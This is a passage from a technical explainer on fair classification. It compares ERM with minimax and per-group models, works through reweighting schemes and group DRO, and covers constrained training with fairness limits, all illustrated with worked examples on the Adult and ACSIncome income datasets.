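The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the ERM model has a higher loss on women than the best model for women does. A combined model could use the best model for women on women and the ERM model on men. This combined model is in the class because the class is expressive. Its loss is lower on women and unchanged on men, so its overall loss is lower than the ERM model's. But the ERM model has the lowest overall loss in the class by definition, so the supposition is false. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the group. Even if women were 1%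 of the data, correcting avoidable mistakes about them would lower the overall loss, because the corrections wouldn't raise the loss on men.

Even when the features don't fully reveal group membership, if a function in the class can pick out part of a group without including anyone else, ERM does as well on those people as the group's own best model. On Adult, for example, the household feature reveals many people's sex. If the features already contain everything about the label that group membership could add, the best possible predictor is the same with or without the group, and it minimises every group's loss at once.

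Singh and colleagues count deep decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks as expressive enough, but they concede that the condition is hard to verify for any particular model class, so they also tested the prediction on data.

### Results on 36 datasets

Singh and colleagues compared ERM with two alternatives: the minimax method of Diana and colleagues, and a separate model for each group. They used five types of model and 36 combinations of dataset and grouping, including Adult and the ACSIncome data for four states, and gave every model the group column. For each type of model they tested whether ERM's worst-group accuracy was, on average, less than one percentage point below the alternative's. A p-value under 0.05 is evidence that it was. On test data the p-values were:

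| Model | ERM against minimax | ERM against one model per group |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |
| Linear support vector classifier | below 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| Decision tree, depth 8 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Random forest | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Neural network | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

ERM passed every time, even with the two linear models, for which the theorem offers no guarantee. Expressiveness mattered more on the training data. When Singh and colleagues measured log loss there instead of accuracy, they could not show that logistic regression trained by ERM kept up with the minimax version (p = 0.73). With random forests, ERM passed (p = 0.001). Decision trees of depth 8 and depth 4 also passed a test on accuracy (p = 0.03 and 0.008), but trees of depth 2 did not (p = 0.14). Failing a test of this kind does not show that minimax training was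 better.

The comparison with minimax training somewhat favours ERM. The minimax neural networks had low accuracy, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation, so ERM may have beaten models that were not fully optimised. The comparison with one model per group avoids this problem. The datasets also overlap considerably, since 24 of the 36 combinations come from the American Community Survey. The tests concern averages, so a large gap on one dataset could go unnoticed.

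When Singh and colleagues removed the group column, random forests trained by ERM and by minimax were still within a point of each other on average on test data (p = 0.006). They left out boosted trees because the minimax program stopped almost immediately on those models, but the large comparison of tree models by Gardner and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

### Where a conflict remains

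With a simple model, there can be a real trade-off between overall and worst-group accuracy, as there is with logistic regression in the toy case. The usual remedy is to use a more flexible model or add a few product terms, and the builder should try these before giving up any overall accuracy.

Scarce data causes a different problem, because the theorem concerns loss on the training examples, not on new cases. A deep enough forest can memorise the training examples. ERM and minimax then tie, since almost no training error is left to reduce in any group. But the forest may still do badly on new cases from a group with few examples.

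A conflict between overall and worst-group accuracy is unavoidable when the label helps define the groups, because no model can recover such groups from the features. Suppose 40 of 100 people with identical features are high earners. Predicting "low" for all of them gives 60% accuracy overall but 0% for high earners. Predicting by coin toss would give 50% for both high and low earners, but overall accuracy would fall to 50%. This is why Delaney and colleagues could raise worst-group accuracy on Adult by 18 points, even with boosted trees, when they defined groups by sex and income together. Singh and colleagues note that an earlier minimax study also found only minor differences from ERM unless labels helped define the groups.

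### What equal rates cost the best possible classifier

Because women and men have different base rates on Adult, demographic parity would reduce accuracy even for a classifier that made no mistakes on the test cases. Equalising the selection rates with the fewest errors would mean predicting a high income for 1,035 women who do not have one, which lowers overall accuracy from 100% to 93.6%. Equal opportunity would not reduce accuracy, since this classifier already finds every high earner.

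For realistic classifiers, Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out the best achievable accuracy for a given limit on the disparity. Assume that each score is the true probability that the person is a high earner. Without a constraint, the most accurate rule predicts "high" above 0.5 for everyone. If the builder limits the gap in selection rates and the classifier may use sex, their result gives each sex its own threshold:

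men's threshold = 0.5 + λ × (women's share of the population)

women's threshold = 0.5 − λ × (men's share of the population)

Here men have the higher selection rate. The number λ is zero if the constraint makes no difference, and it grows as the limit tightens. Adult has twice as many men as women, so selecting one more woman changes the women's rate twice as much as rejecting one man changes the men's. It is therefore worth accepting a larger loss of accuracy to select a woman than to reject a man, and the women's threshold moves twice as far as the men's.

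If the classifier is not allowed to use sex, the best threshold varies from person to person and is higher for people whose other features suggest they are men. The constraint tends to reduce accuracy more when the features that predict income are also better predictors of sex.

The cost itself is easy to calculate. Changing the prediction for a person with score *s* loses |2*s* − 1| correct predictions on average. Adding this up over everyone whose prediction changes gives the total. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women with these scores:

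| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 70 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier selects 40 men and 20 women, and its expected accuracy is 80.5% for men and 87% for women. Rejecting the ten men at 0.55 halves the gap in selection rates and loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 correct prediction. Accepting the ten women at 0.40 closes the rest of the gap and loses 10 × 0.2 = 2. Both selection rates are now 30%, and overall accuracy has fallen from 83.75% to 82.25%. Closing the second half of the gap lost twice as many correct predictions as closing the first, in line with Menon and Williamson's proof that the accuracy loss is convex, meaning each further reduction of the same size loses at least as much accuracy as the one before.

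Accuracy fell in both groups, to 79.5% for men and 85% for women. A builder who cared about worst-group accuracy would have left the thresholds at 0.5, which is the most accurate threshold for each group when the scores are correct. A good enough model removes the conflict between overall and worst-group accuracy, but its selection rates may still be unequal.

Enforcing parity does not reduce accuracy if the most accurate classifier already stays within the permitted disparity, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains. Equal base rates do not guarantee this. If everyone in one group has a 0.4 probability of a positive label, while half of another group has a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0, both base rates are 40%, but the most accurate classifier selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

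Other criteria lead to similar rules. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues showed that the optimal classifier under equal opportunity also uses group-specific thresholds, and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends threshold corrections to several sensitive features. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) considered every possible decision rule and a wide range of fairness measures, and found that the Pareto frontier consists of group-specific threshold rules regardless of how the model is trained. For some measures, the best rule selects people *below* a cut-off, who are less likely to be true positives than those above it.

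### An accounting identity

Closing one gap often opens another. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for how much unfairness of certain kinds must remain. It applies to scores that are globally calibrated, meaning that among all people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% are high earners. It covers two kinds of gap between groups:

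- miscalibration, the difference in the share of high earners among people with the same score;
- imbalance, the difference in average score among people with the same true label.

The identity is

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share,

where the mean squared error is the average of (label − score)², and the last factor is one group's share of the high earners minus its share of the low earners. Each gap's weight is the share of the population at that score or label, multiplied by the two groups' shares there. A gap therefore counts most where many people from both groups are present.

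The proof splits the covariance between label and group into a part within each score and a part between scores. The within-score part is the weighted miscalibration. Because the score is calibrated, the between-score part equals the covariance between score and group, which splits into the weighted imbalance and a between-label part. Subtracting the between-label part from the covariance between label and group leaves the right-hand side.

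Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for plain yes-or-no predictions, which applies to the logistic regression on Adult whose confusion matrices Zhang and colleagues published. Everyone whom the model predicts to be a high earner gets a score of 74.5%, the share of them who are, and everyone else gets 11.2%. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.1170. Men are 84.66% of high earners and 61.15% of low earners, a difference of 0.2351. The right-hand side is thus 0.1170 × 0.2351 = 0.0275. The left-hand side has four parts:

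| Gap, men minus women | Size | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of high earners among those predicted "high" | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Share of high earners among those predicted "low" | 0.094 | 0.189 | 0.0178 |
| Average score of high earners | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.0016 |
| Average score of low earners | 0.042 | 0.181 | 0.0077 |
| Total | | | 0.0275 |

Miscalibration makes up about two-thirds of the total. Among people the model predicts to be low earners, 14.7% of men are actually high earners, compared with 5.3% of women. If the builder removed both gaps in average score without changing the mean squared error, the weighted miscalibration would rise from 0.0182 to 0.0275. Only a more accurate score reduces the total. A well-known impossibility result shows that all the gaps can be zero at once only if the score is perfect or the base rates are equal.

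Elzayn and Goldin checked the equation on Adult, COMPAS and two banking datasets by gradually adding features to four types of model. As the models became more accurate, the total shrank roughly as predicted. Since the equation is a mathematical identity, this mostly confirms that recalibration and sampling error have little effect in practice. Their test of existing fairness methods is more informative. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other and to lower accuracy, which raised the total. When Elzayn and Goldin increased the penalty on imbalance in a logistic regression, imbalance fell but miscalibration and the total both rose.

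They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. That holds for this total, but gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a model with two large gaps can have a total of zero. The identity applies to only two groups at a time, and neither group's accuracy appears in it. A model could lower its mean squared error by predicting better for women and worse for men, and the total would shrink even though worst-group accuracy fell.

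### Biased labels and noisy features

All these calculations treat the recorded labels as correct. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, object that researchers often blame biased labels for unfair models and then use the same labels to measure accuracy.

Suppose that 40 of 100 female job applicants and 40 of 100 male applicants are qualified, but past recruiters wrongly marked ten of the qualified women as unqualified. A classifier that reproduces the recruiters' records selects 30 women. Its accuracy for women is 100% on the recorded labels and 90% on the true ones. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity selects the same 30 women and ten more, so its accuracy for women is 90% on the recorded labels. If the extra ten are the women whom the recruiters misjudged, its accuracy on the true labels is 100%. If they are unqualified, it is 80%. Parity can therefore raise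 true accuracy, but whether it does depends on which extra women the classifier selects.

Real datasets rarely include unbiased labels, so Wick and colleagues simulated them, partly based on COMPAS. Fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels and more accurate on the unbiased ones. *ABCFair* (2024) reports the same reversal on a real school-performance dataset that has both kinds of label. The methods with the best apparent trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

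The simulations assume that the true labels are independent of group. Wick and colleagues say that their conclusions do not apply where this is false, and that enforcing parity could then reduce accuracy. In their experiments, most fairness methods worked when the labels were biased but not when the selection of training cases was biased. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines these experiments, found the opposite for one reweighting method, which corrected biased selection but not biased labels.

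Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, treat the labels as correct and attribute the bias to the features. In their example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified candidates average 0 and qualified ones average 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates the candidates less well. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cut-off is 2 for the privileged group, with an error of 2.3%, and 2.5 for the other group, with an error of 6.7%. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 equalises the true positive rates but raises that group's error to 9.1%.

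If unqualified candidates in the disadvantaged group also averaged 0, a cut-off of 2 would be both fair and optimal. Dutta and colleagues prove that such an "ideal" distribution always exists, so its existence is no evidence that a particular dataset is a distorted version of it. There can also be many such distributions. Their result about new features is more useful in practice. An additional feature separates the classes better if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In the example, a second test whose averages differ by 1 would reduce the disadvantaged group's lowest possible error from 6.7% to 5.7%.

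For Adult and ACSIncome, the label-bias argument depends on what the prediction is used for. The surveys asked about income, and men did earn more than women, so the assumption of equal true labels is false for income itself. The assumption is more plausible if a lender treats income as a measure of something else, such as reliability.

### Comparing a shared model with one model per group

A simple check, suggested by the theorem of Singh and colleagues, is to compare the shared model on each group's test cases with a model of the same kind trained on that group's data alone. Both models should use the same features and get the same amount of tuning. This check reveals the problem in the toy case, where the shared model that sees only the feature scores 0% on the small group and the separate model scores 100%.

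If the separate model is clearly better for the worst-off group, the shared model's fit is a compromise between groups. The builder can try adding the group column or product terms, or using a more flexible base model, and then repeat the comparison. A trade-off remains only if these changes fail or the rules forbid them, for instance by barring the classifier from using sex as an input.

If the two models are about equally accurate, giving up accuracy on the other groups is unlikely to help the worst-off group, since even a model built only for that group does no better. On Adult, that would mean that men's higher error comes from the features, noise in the data or the limits of the base model, rather than from a trade-off with accuracy on women.

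If a separate model does worse than the shared one, the group usually has too few examples and benefits from what the shared model learns from everyone else. In that case the check doesn't usefully estimate the accuracy achievable for the group. Small groups also make the comparison imprecise. The three smallest race categories in Adult together have about 800 test cases, and an accuracy near 90% measured on so few has a margin of error of about two points. Testing both models on the same people and counting the cases where only one is right gives a more precise comparison than two separate accuracy figures.

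## Reweighting the training data

If a group's own model clearly beats the shared one, and neither extra features nor a more flexible base model closes the difference, the builder can change how much each person counts in training. Reweighting multiplies each person's loss by a fixed weight *w*, so training minimises

(1/*n*) × [ *w*₁ℓ(*y*₁, *f*(*x*₁)) + … + *w*ₙℓ(*y*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ)) ].

Giving a person a weight of 2 has the same effect on the training loss as adding a second copy of their row. The developer calculates the weights once, from the training data, and tests the model on unweighted data. Adversarial reweighting and group DRO instead keep changing the weights during training.

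Researchers use similar names for schemes with different aims. For instance, *IFFair* (2025) tests two versions of a baseline called "IPW". One weights people inversely to the size of their group, and the other inversely to the number of people who share both their group and their label. Both differ from the scheme that fairness researchers call "reweighing".

### Removing the link between group and label

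Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe reweighing, a method they had introduced in an earlier paper. Everyone with the same group and label gets the weight

*w*(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of the data this combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually has.

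Kamiran and Calders illustrate reweighting with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women were accepted. If sex and acceptance were unrelated, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data, but they make up 20%, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. Weighting makes the acceptance rate 60% for both sexes without changing any labels.

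Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) point out in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* that some learners, such as nearest-neighbour methods, cannot easily use weights. The builder can instead resample the data, drawing rows with replacement until each combination reaches its target size. Kamiran and Calders also tried preferential sampling, which duplicates and removes the rows closest to the boundary between the two predictions rather than rows chosen at random.

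### Three sets of weights for Adult

Group-balanced weighting is simpler and gives each group the same total weight. With *n* training examples and K groups, each member of a group of size *n*_g gets a weight of *n*/(K*n*_g), so training minimises the unweighted average of the groups' mean losses. A third scheme gives the same total weight to every combination of group and label.

The totals that Kamiran and Calders and Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, report for Adult fix the number of people in each combination of sex and income, and hence all the weights:

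| | Women, high income | Women, low income | Men, high income | Men, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,769 | 14,423 | 9,918 | 22,732 |
| Kamiran–Calders weight | 2.19 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| Equal weight for each sex | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Equal weight for each combination | 6.90 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.54 |

The Kamiran–Calders weights give high-earning women and low-earning men more influence and everyone else less. Women's share of the total weight is still one third.

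Giving each sex equal total weight raises women's share of the weighted data to half, but nearly 90% of the women's weight belongs to low earners. The overall share of high earners therefore falls from 23.9% to 20.7%. A model that could not tell the sexes apart would then predict high incomes less readily, which would not help if the concern is that high-earning women are being overlooked.

Balancing all four combinations has a much stronger effect on high-earning women, whose share of the weight rises from 3.6% to 25%.

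### How label-dependent weights move the threshold

If 40 of 100 women with identical features are high earners, ordinary training gives each of them a score of 0.40 and predicts "low". With the Kamiran–Calders weights, the high earners count for 40 × 2.19 = 87.6 and the low earners for 60 × 0.854 = 51.2, so the score rises to 0.63 and the prediction becomes "high". For 100 men with identical features, 40 of them high earners, the weights lower the score from 0.40 to 0.32.

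In general, if a model is flexible enough to fit these shares and has sex as an input, weighting is equivalent to keeping the original score and changing the threshold from 0.5 to

*w*(low) / [*w*(low) + *w*(high)].

| Weights | Equivalent threshold, women | Equivalent threshold, men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kamiran–Calders | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Equal for each sex | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal for each combination | 0.11 | 0.30 |

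If the model's scores are correct probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy for each sex. The Kamiran–Calders weights in effect move the thresholds away from 0.5, so they would lower accuracy for women and, slightly, for men. They narrow the gap in selection rates but do not raise worst-group accuracy unless the original model was badly fitted. Giving each combination of sex and income equal total weight moves the thresholds to the base rates, 10.9% for women and 30.4% for men. The model then finds many more high earners but also misclassifies many more low earners.

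The Kamiran–Calders weights also do not guarantee demographic parity. They remove the association between sex and income from the training labels, but the features may still carry it into the predictions. For example, if the features determined income exactly, a flexible model trained with the weights would still classify everyone correctly, so it would select 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men.

On Adult, Kamiran and Calders measured the gap in selection rates between men and women by tenfold cross-validation, which tests every person on a model trained without them. A decision tree had a gap of 16.5 points and an accuracy of 86.05%. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling produced the often-quoted result of a 3.3-point gap with 84.3% accuracy. Reweighing kept accuracy high but offered a somewhat worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap.

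Oldfield and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with logistic regression on Adult. Reweighing removed the entire 19.5-point gap in the training labels, which it does by construction. In the model's predictions, the selection-rate gap and most other disparities shrank across thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, while balanced accuracy stayed about the same. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so it gives high earners as much weight as low earners, who are three times as numerous. It can therefore stay the same while overall accuracy falls, and it does not show whether predictions improved for men or for women.

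### Equal weight is not minimax

Giving each sex equal total weight means that a one-point rise in either sex's error adds the same amount to the training loss. This moves the model that minimizes the loss along the Pareto frontier, but it will be the minimax model, the one with the lowest worst-group error, only by coincidence.

When two groups are weighted equally, a model that is 90% accurate on one and 80% accurate on the other averages 85%, as does a model with accuracies of 87% and 83%. A third model, with 96% and 75%, averages 85.5% and would rank first, although its worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the three.

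On Adult, weighting the sexes equally moves weight in the wrong direction. Women gain weight because they are the smaller group, but men have the higher error. Raising worst-group accuracy between the sexes would mean giving still more weight to men, who already make up two-thirds of the data. If men's error stays above women's all along the frontier, as Chen and colleagues' noise estimates suggest, the minimax solution puts all the weight on men and uses women's error only to break ties. Errors on a smaller group add less to the average that ERM minimizes, but the smaller group need not have the higher error rate.

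### Why weights can stop mattering

Weighting the training data by group alone makes no difference if one model is best for every group, as in the theorem of Singh and colleagues. But weights that depend on the label change which prediction is best for people with identical features.

Memorisation can cancel both kinds. If a model fits every training example perfectly, each loss is zero, and a weighted sum of zeros is zero for any weights. That leaves open which of the many perfect fits training will find. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that for linear models with squared loss the answer does not depend on the weights either. Their argument has three steps:

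1. Gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, changes the coefficients by adding multiples of the training examples' feature vectors. Weights alter the size of each multiple but not the set of vectors available.
2. If those vectors are linearly independent, only one combination of them, added to the starting point, fits every label.
3. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero must therefore end at that combination.

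In a small demonstration, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, group-balanced weights and group DRO all converged to the same coefficients. The proof also covers weights that change during training, and an approximate version holds for very wide neural networks.

The details differ for logistic loss, which approaches zero without reaching it. Once a linear classifier separates the two classes, further training scales up its coefficients while its boundary moves towards the one with the widest margin between the classes. The examples' weights don't affect that widest-margin boundary, which depends on where the examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

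In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, for most ratios, the share of images classified as dogs no longer depended on the weights. Networks trained with different weight ratios agreed about individual test images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values.

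Early stopping and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, both preserve some of the effect of reweighting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not help. Zhai and colleagues proved that regularisation must be strong enough to lower training performance noticeably, or the model stays close to unweighted ERM. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a given weight, such as 4, then depends on the strength of the penalty.

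How far this applies to income data depends on the base model:

- Logistic regression on Adult has far more people than coefficients and gets about 15% of them wrong, so weights keep their effect however long training runs. The same goes for shallow trees and for boosted trees that stop early.
- A tree grown until every leaf contains a single label makes the same prediction in each leaf whatever the weights. Weights can still influence which splits it chooses.
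- A one-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example, so duplicating rows does nothing. With seven neighbours, duplicates can outvote the others.
- Large neural networks and boosted trees with very many rounds may fit nearly all the training data, and are then open to the problem that Byrd and Lipton found.

No model can correctly classify two people who have identical features but different incomes, so reweighting still has some effect on a dataset with many such pairs. A developer can check whether the weights matter by measuring training accuracy for each combination of group and label. If it is close to 100% for every combination, changing the weights will probably achieve little without more regularisation.

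### Simple balancing against group DRO

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether elaborate methods for raising worst-group accuracy did better than balancing the data, using two image and two text datasets. They defined each group by class and attribute together, such as blond men in the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs. Balanced weighting drew examples from each group equally often, while subsampling discarded examples until all groups were the same size as the smallest. They ran each method five times with each of 50 random combinations of settings and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

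| Worst-group accuracy on test data | ERM | Balanced weighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI (relation between sentences) | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

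Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO averages 81.3%, the same as balanced weighting, while subsampling averages 82.2%. Subsampling took about 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

How models were selected mattered more than which of these methods was used. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. In a separate toy problem with 1,200 noise features, balanced weighting worked only with careful early stopping, as the theory of memorisation predicts.

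Later methods avoid memorisation by refitting only the network's last layer, which has few parameters. According to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023), training a network normally and then refitting this layer on held-out, group-balanced data gives results similar to group DRO.

These results transfer poorly to Adult and ACSIncome. In Waterbirds, the background is a misleading clue but the bird itself determines the label, so a model that learns to ignore the background can become more accurate on the rare groups while losing little accuracy on the others. The features in a census record don't determine whether someone earns more than $50,000, so balancing the combinations of sex and income would mostly trade errors on one income group for errors on the other.

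### What weighting costs

Large weights make a model depend on few people. Survey statisticians summarise the loss with the effective sample size,

*n*_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is the number of equally weighted people whose average would be about as precise. It equals *n* if all weights are the same. For equal weight on the four combinations of sex and income in Adult, it is

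48,842² / (1,769 × 6.90² + 14,423 × 0.85² + 9,918 × 1.23² + 22,732 × 0.54²) ≈ 20,500.

The Kamiran–Calders weights are much milder and leave about 45,600.

The problem becomes severe when groups are finer. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) gives counts by race, sex and income for the 45,222 people in the Adult dataset who have no missing values. Only nine of them are high-earning women in the race category "Other".

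| Groups given equal weight | Largest weight | Effective sample size | People left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sexes | 1.5 | 43,300 | 32,384 |
| 4 combinations of sex and income | 6.9 | 20,500 | 7,076 |
| 5 races | 26 | 4,100 | 1,765 |
| 20 combinations of race, sex and income | 251 | 1,350 | 180 |

In the last row, those nine women carry 5% of the total weight, and one mislabelled income among them counts as much as 251 ordinary errors. The effective sample size is a rough guide for a classifier, since people in other groups still help it learn patterns that all groups share. But a low value is a sign that the fitted model may change a lot from one sample to the next.

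Subsampling loses even more because it discards rows instead of giving them little weight. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first because it is fast and less sensitive to regularisation. But speed matters little for a logistic regression on Adult, and subsampling to balance the sexes would remove half of the men, the group with the lower accuracy.

Label-dependent weights also distort the scores. The 100 women with a 40% chance of a high income got a score of 0.63, and a lender who read it as a probability would badly overestimate their chance of a high income. Recalibration corrects the scores by comparing them with actual outcomes on unweighted data, separately for each sex if the distortion differs between them. But this returns the women's score to about 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 again predicts "low" for all of them. To keep the decisions that reweighting produced, the builder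 would have to use thresholds of about 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men.

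## Training under a fairness constraint and adjusting thresholds

In constrained training and threshold adjustment, the builder sets the maximum acceptable disparity, called the slack, and the method looks for the most accurate classifier within that limit. Constrained training applies the limit while fitting the model, and threshold adjustment applies it afterwards by giving each group its own cut-off on the model's score. Fixed weights also push a model in a chosen direction, but the builder learns how much disparity remains only after training.

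### From a limit to a price

If the builder wants similar selection rates for men and women on Adult, the problem is

minimise error(*f*) subject to |rate_men(*f*) − rate_women(*f*)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the slack. The absolute value stands for two limits, because neither sex's rate may exceed the other's by more than ε. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for such problems, gives each limit a multiplier of zero or more, which works like a price for breaking it:

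L = error + λ₁(rate_men − rate_women − ε) + λ₂(rate_women − rate_men − ε).

Suppose an opponent sets the multipliers to make L as large as possible. If the model breaks a limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily large by raising that limit's multiplier. If the model keeps both limits, the opponent can do no better than to set both multipliers to zero, so L equals the error. The model with the lowest L against this opponent is therefore the most accurate one within the slack.

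For fixed multipliers, L is a sum of costs for individual people. Write λ for λ₁ − λ₂ and *p* for a sex's share of the data. Predicting "high" then costs λ/*p*_men extra for a man and λ/*p*_women less for a woman. Men are about two-thirds of Adult, so with λ = 0.1 the surcharge for men is 0.15 and the discount for women is 0.30:

| | Cost of predicting "low" | Cost of predicting "high" | Equivalent weight |
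|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning woman | 1 | −0.30 | 1.30 |
| Low-earning woman | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| High-earning man | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Low-earning man | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Only the difference between the two costs matters, so training with these costs is the same as training with the weights in the last column. These weights follow the same pattern as the Kamiran–Calders weights. If λ rises above one third, the discount for women exceeds 1. Predicting "high" then has a lower cost than predicting "low" even for a low-earning woman, so the program in effect trains on her as a high earner.

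### The reductions approach

The right λ depends on the data and the base model. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, find it by playing the contest above as a game over many rounds. One player sets the multipliers and the other, the learner, picks a model:

1. The multipliers start out equal.
2. The learner trains a model on the current costs. Any base model that accepts weights will do.
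3. The multiplier player measures the disparity on the training data and raises the price of each broken limit relative to the others.
4. The program averages all the models so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small tolerance by changing course.

The result is a randomised mixture that uses a randomly drawn model to make each new person's prediction. A mixture can have a lower error than any single model that stays within the slack. Suppose one model has an error of 14% and a gap of 17 points, another has an error of 16% and a gap of 1 point, and the slack is 5 points. Using the first model a quarter of the time gives a gap of 5 points and an error of 15.5%, half a point lower than using the second model alone.

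Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture's error is close to the lowest possible within the slack. However, the mixture may exceed the slack by about 1/B, where B is the program's cap on the sum of the multipliers. Raising B tightens the constraint but requires more rounds. Sampling error adds a further overshoot, which is larger for small groups.

Their definition of disparity also differs from the usual one because it compares each group's rate with the overall rate. Women make up a third of the Adult dataset, so their distance from the overall rate is two-thirds of the gap between the sexes. A slack of 2 points therefore allows a gap of 3 points between women and men.

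A practical drawback of randomisation is that two people with identical features may get different predictions, as the Alan Turing Institute's guide *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* notes. A developer who wants a single model can instead train one for each of a range of multipliers and pick the best. With two groups and demographic parity, this means varying one number. With four groups it means varying three, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

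Agarwal and colleagues tested the mixture on Adult and three other datasets, with logistic regression and boosted trees. It matched or beat reweighting, relabelling and threshold adjustment, within the margin of error. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity. Threshold adjustment removed the disparity but sometimes made more errors, though they ran it only at exact equality.

The method can fail completely if the base model memorises the training data. Delaney and colleagues applied it to Adult with an equal opportunity constraint and two base models at their default settings. Both models fitted every training label, so the true positive rate on the training data was 100% for each group and the method had no gap to penalise. On test data, the gap was 8.8 points for a decision tree and 7.5 for a random forest. Choosing thresholds on held-out data instead cut the gaps to 1.1 and 3.3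 points, respectively, at the same accuracy (81% for the decision tree and 86% for the random forest).

### Smooth substitutes for a rate

The reductions approach uses an existing program to fit the classifier. Many other methods build the fairness constraint into the fitting itself. In these methods, rates are difficult to use with gradient descent because, like zero-one loss, they have no useful gradient.

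The simplest remedy, which *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) sets out along with others, replaces the yes-or-no prediction with the raw score. Here the raw score is a number that is positive for a prediction of "high" and negative for "low". The constraint then limits the gap in average raw scores, which need not track the gap in selection rates:

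| | Raw scores | Average | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten men | five at +1, five at −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Ten women | one at +9, nine at −1 | 0 | 10% |

The substitute gap is zero, but the real gap is 40 points. The opposite error can happen just as easily. If five women scored +3 and five scored −1, the selection rates would be equal, but the average scores would differ by 1, and the program would change a model that already met the goal.

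A model can also satisfy a substitute constraint with coefficients that are all close to zero. Everyone then gets nearly the same score, so the substitute gap almost vanishes, but the predictions become almost useless. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports that one widely used substitute pulls logistic regression towards this solution. It also reports that enforcing the true rates tends to leave many people almost exactly on the threshold, so a slight change in the data can bring the disparity back.

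Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, use the substitute only to compute gradients. The learner follows the substitute's gradient, while the multiplier player uses the true rates. The multiplier therefore keeps rising as long as the real constraint is violated, even if the substitute is satisfied. The theory again requires a randomised mixture, but of at most *m* + 1 models for *m* constraints. Cotter and colleagues also give a version that returns a single model, without a guarantee.

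They prefer constraints to the common alternative of adding a disparity penalty to the loss. A slack of 3 points means the same thing whatever other constraints are present, but the effect of a penalty weight of 3 depends on the other terms in the loss.

### A benchmark with neural networks

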